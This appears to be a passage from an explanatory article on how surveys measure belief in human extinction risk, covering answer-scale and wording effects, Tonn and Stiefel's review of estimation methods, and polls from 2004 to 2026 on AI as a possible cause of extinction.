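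At a constant risk of 5% per century, the chance of extinction reaches 50% after about 1,350 years and 92% after 5,000. Someone who believes the risk is at this level should answer yes to Tonn's question and give a date more than a thousand years away.

But a person who estimates 5% could just as consistently answer no if they expect the risk to fall to almost nothing after this century, because the total risk would then be only slightly above 5%. Without knowing what people expect after this century, nobody can turn Tonn's 45% into a probability, or use a 5% median to work out how many people would have said yes in 2004.

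Respondents do not seem to apply a constant risk. If everyone in the 2018 study had done so, the median of 5% for 100 years would imply medians of about 2.5% for 50 years and 23% for 500 years. The actual medians were 1% and 20%. The 500-year median is close to what a constant risk implies, but the 50-year median is less than half of it. People who applied a constant risk but rounded small numbers down could also produce this pattern.

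### The effect of the answer scale

Each point on Randle and Eckersley's eleven-point scale had a number, a verbal description and odds. The lowest point was labelled "No chance, almost no chance (1 in 100)", and the next "Very slight possibility (1 in 10)". A person who thought the risk was 5% had to choose between 1% and 10%. For someone who thought it was one in a million, the closest option was the lowest point, whose stated odds are 10,000 times higher.

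The scale's verbal labels also fit its odds poorly. "Slight possibility" stood for two chances in ten, so anyone who went by the words could report a 20% risk of extinction while meaning that it was unlikely. About 14% of respondents chose 50% or 60%, and some of them may have picked the middle of the scale because they had no idea.

Participants in the 2018 study could type any percentage into a box, but for the 50-year question only 5% typed a number between 0 and 1, while 34% typed 0 and 19% typed 1. The share who typed 0 fell to 20% for 100 years and 7% for 500. A 0 might mean that the participant thought extinction was impossible in that time, or it might be a very different belief, such as 0.3%, rounded to a whole number.

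Offering small numbers encourages people to choose them, but it does not make the results stable. In 2017 Spencer Greenberg, who runs online studies, gave participants eighteen options, six below 1%. Two samples of more than 200 people answered the same question about the next 50 years. The median was 1% in one and less than a thousandth of 1% in the other. Across his studies, the means stayed between 11% and 18%.

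The participants in 2018 were nevertheless confident in their 50-year estimates, with a median confidence of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100. Yet 49 of the 395 volunteered in a comment box that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

Instructions and examples can also affect answers. In the March 2023 experiment, Coleman and colleagues gave some of their 568 American participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. The training contained no new facts about threats to humanity, but trained participants gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, compared with 12% in the control group.

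Even the control group's 12% was more than double the 5% that Americans gave in 2024. The 2023 question named nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples, while the 2024 question named no causes. People often judge an event more probable when they see specific ways it could happen, an effect psychologists call unpacking. This may explain the difference, though the surveys also had different participants and took place a year apart.

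### Tonn's own assessment of the methods

In *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, Tonn and Stiefel (2013) argue that none of the existing estimates of the probability of extinction came from a rigorous method suited to such risks. They compare asking people directly for a probability, which they call simple elicitation, with six alternatives.

Three of the alternatives were established methods: a Bayesian method that considers the evidence as a whole, imprecise probabilities (ranges instead of single numbers), and Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that link events by the probability of each one given the others. The three newer methods were models of how trends influence one another, computer-intensive modelling of possible worlds, and elicitation that uses extinction scenarios as anchors, in which people consider scenarios like those in the 2009 special issue before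 they give a number.

Tonn and Stiefel judge the methods by their accuracy in other fields, the effort they require, and whether they can model extinction and use scientific estimates of the events that contribute to it. They also consider whether academics and policymakers would trust the results and whether outsiders could understand them. They recommend combining the methods.

This makes sense because the methods fail in different ways. Direct questions are easy to ask, but the answers change with the scale and the wording. Anchoring gives people something concrete to think about, but a vivid story can inflate their estimates. A Bayesian network requires its builder to state every step, but someone still has to supply the probabilities, and there is no record of past human extinctions to take them from. A network can improve an estimate of the risk, but it would not have helped Tonn much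 in 2004, because he wanted to know what ordinary people believed and had to ask them to find out.

### AI as a cause of extinction

Experts had estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction before Tonn's article appeared. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal poll of participants at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. They rated superintelligent AI and weapons made with molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) as the most likely specific causes, at 5% each, followed by war in general at 4%, an engineered pandemic at 2% and nuclear war at 1%.

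The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause at least a billion deaths was 5%, the same as for extinction. For nuclear war, the medians were 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction. The typical participant seems to have thought that an AI disaster on that scale would probably leave nobody alive, but that a nuclear war would leave survivors.

The poll is now mainly of historical interest. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are more likely than other experts to take the risk seriously. Sandberg and Bostrom also warn of unpacking and other biases. They note that they left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. Counting the blanks as zeros would have lowered the averages and possibly the medians.

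Few people name AI when surveys ask for likely causes of extinction without offering a list. The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit organisation, asked people to write down the three most likely causes of extinction by 2100, and about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), which reports a Rethink Priorities survey, used the same format and estimates that 9% of adults in Great Britain would name AI. Many more would name climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%), or asteroids and other cosmic events (25%).

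Giving people a list of options changes the result. When the polling company YouGov asked Britons in 2023 to pick up to three causes from a list, about 17% chose AI or robots. Elsey and Moss point out that YouGov's respondents seem to have picked only about two causes each, while most of their own respondents named three. All else equal, a smaller percentage should therefore have chosen each cause in the YouGov poll. This was true of climate change, which 38% chose instead of 58%, but the percentage for AI was higher. Elsey and Moss suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly.

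Naming a cause doesn't show how likely someone thinks it is. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey asked Americans for the probability that AI would cause extinction before 2100. The median answer was about 15%, although the most common was around 1%. That median is three times the 5% that Americans gave Coleman and colleagues for extinction from *all* causes over a slightly longer period. The two figures can't both be accurate measures of the same public's beliefs, because the risk from AI is only part of the total. The surveys had different respondents, but asking about AI alone probably also makes the risk from it seem larger than when respondents have to think of the causes themselves.

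### Concern about AI

Most recent polls ask how concerned people are. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 US adults about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Forty-six percent were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat), and more people were concerned about at least four other possible causes. In early 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will. The lower figure for the broader category suggests that naming a particular threat raises concern, much as it raises estimates of probability.

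Concern about AI has grown since 2023, but not among conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

News reports do not always distinguish fear from perceived risk, though a person can see a moderate risk without feeling much fear, and vice versa. On 16 September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the word "fear" in its headline. The same day, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds see a moderate risk, apparently citing the same poll.

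Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. This wording is much weaker than YouGov's, since something that could potentially threaten human survival may never end it. The four answers also included no neutral option, and Roser observes that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In a June 2026 Pew survey that included a middle answer, 37% chose it.

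Roser reported the Quinnipiac result in November 2026 and added that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But people's level of concern doesn't show how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who puts it at 20% may have decided not to worry about things they can't change. Some of the unconcerned 25% may also believe there is a risk, but think it is small or distant.

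When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 73% therefore does not mean that most Americans fear AI systems acting on their own.
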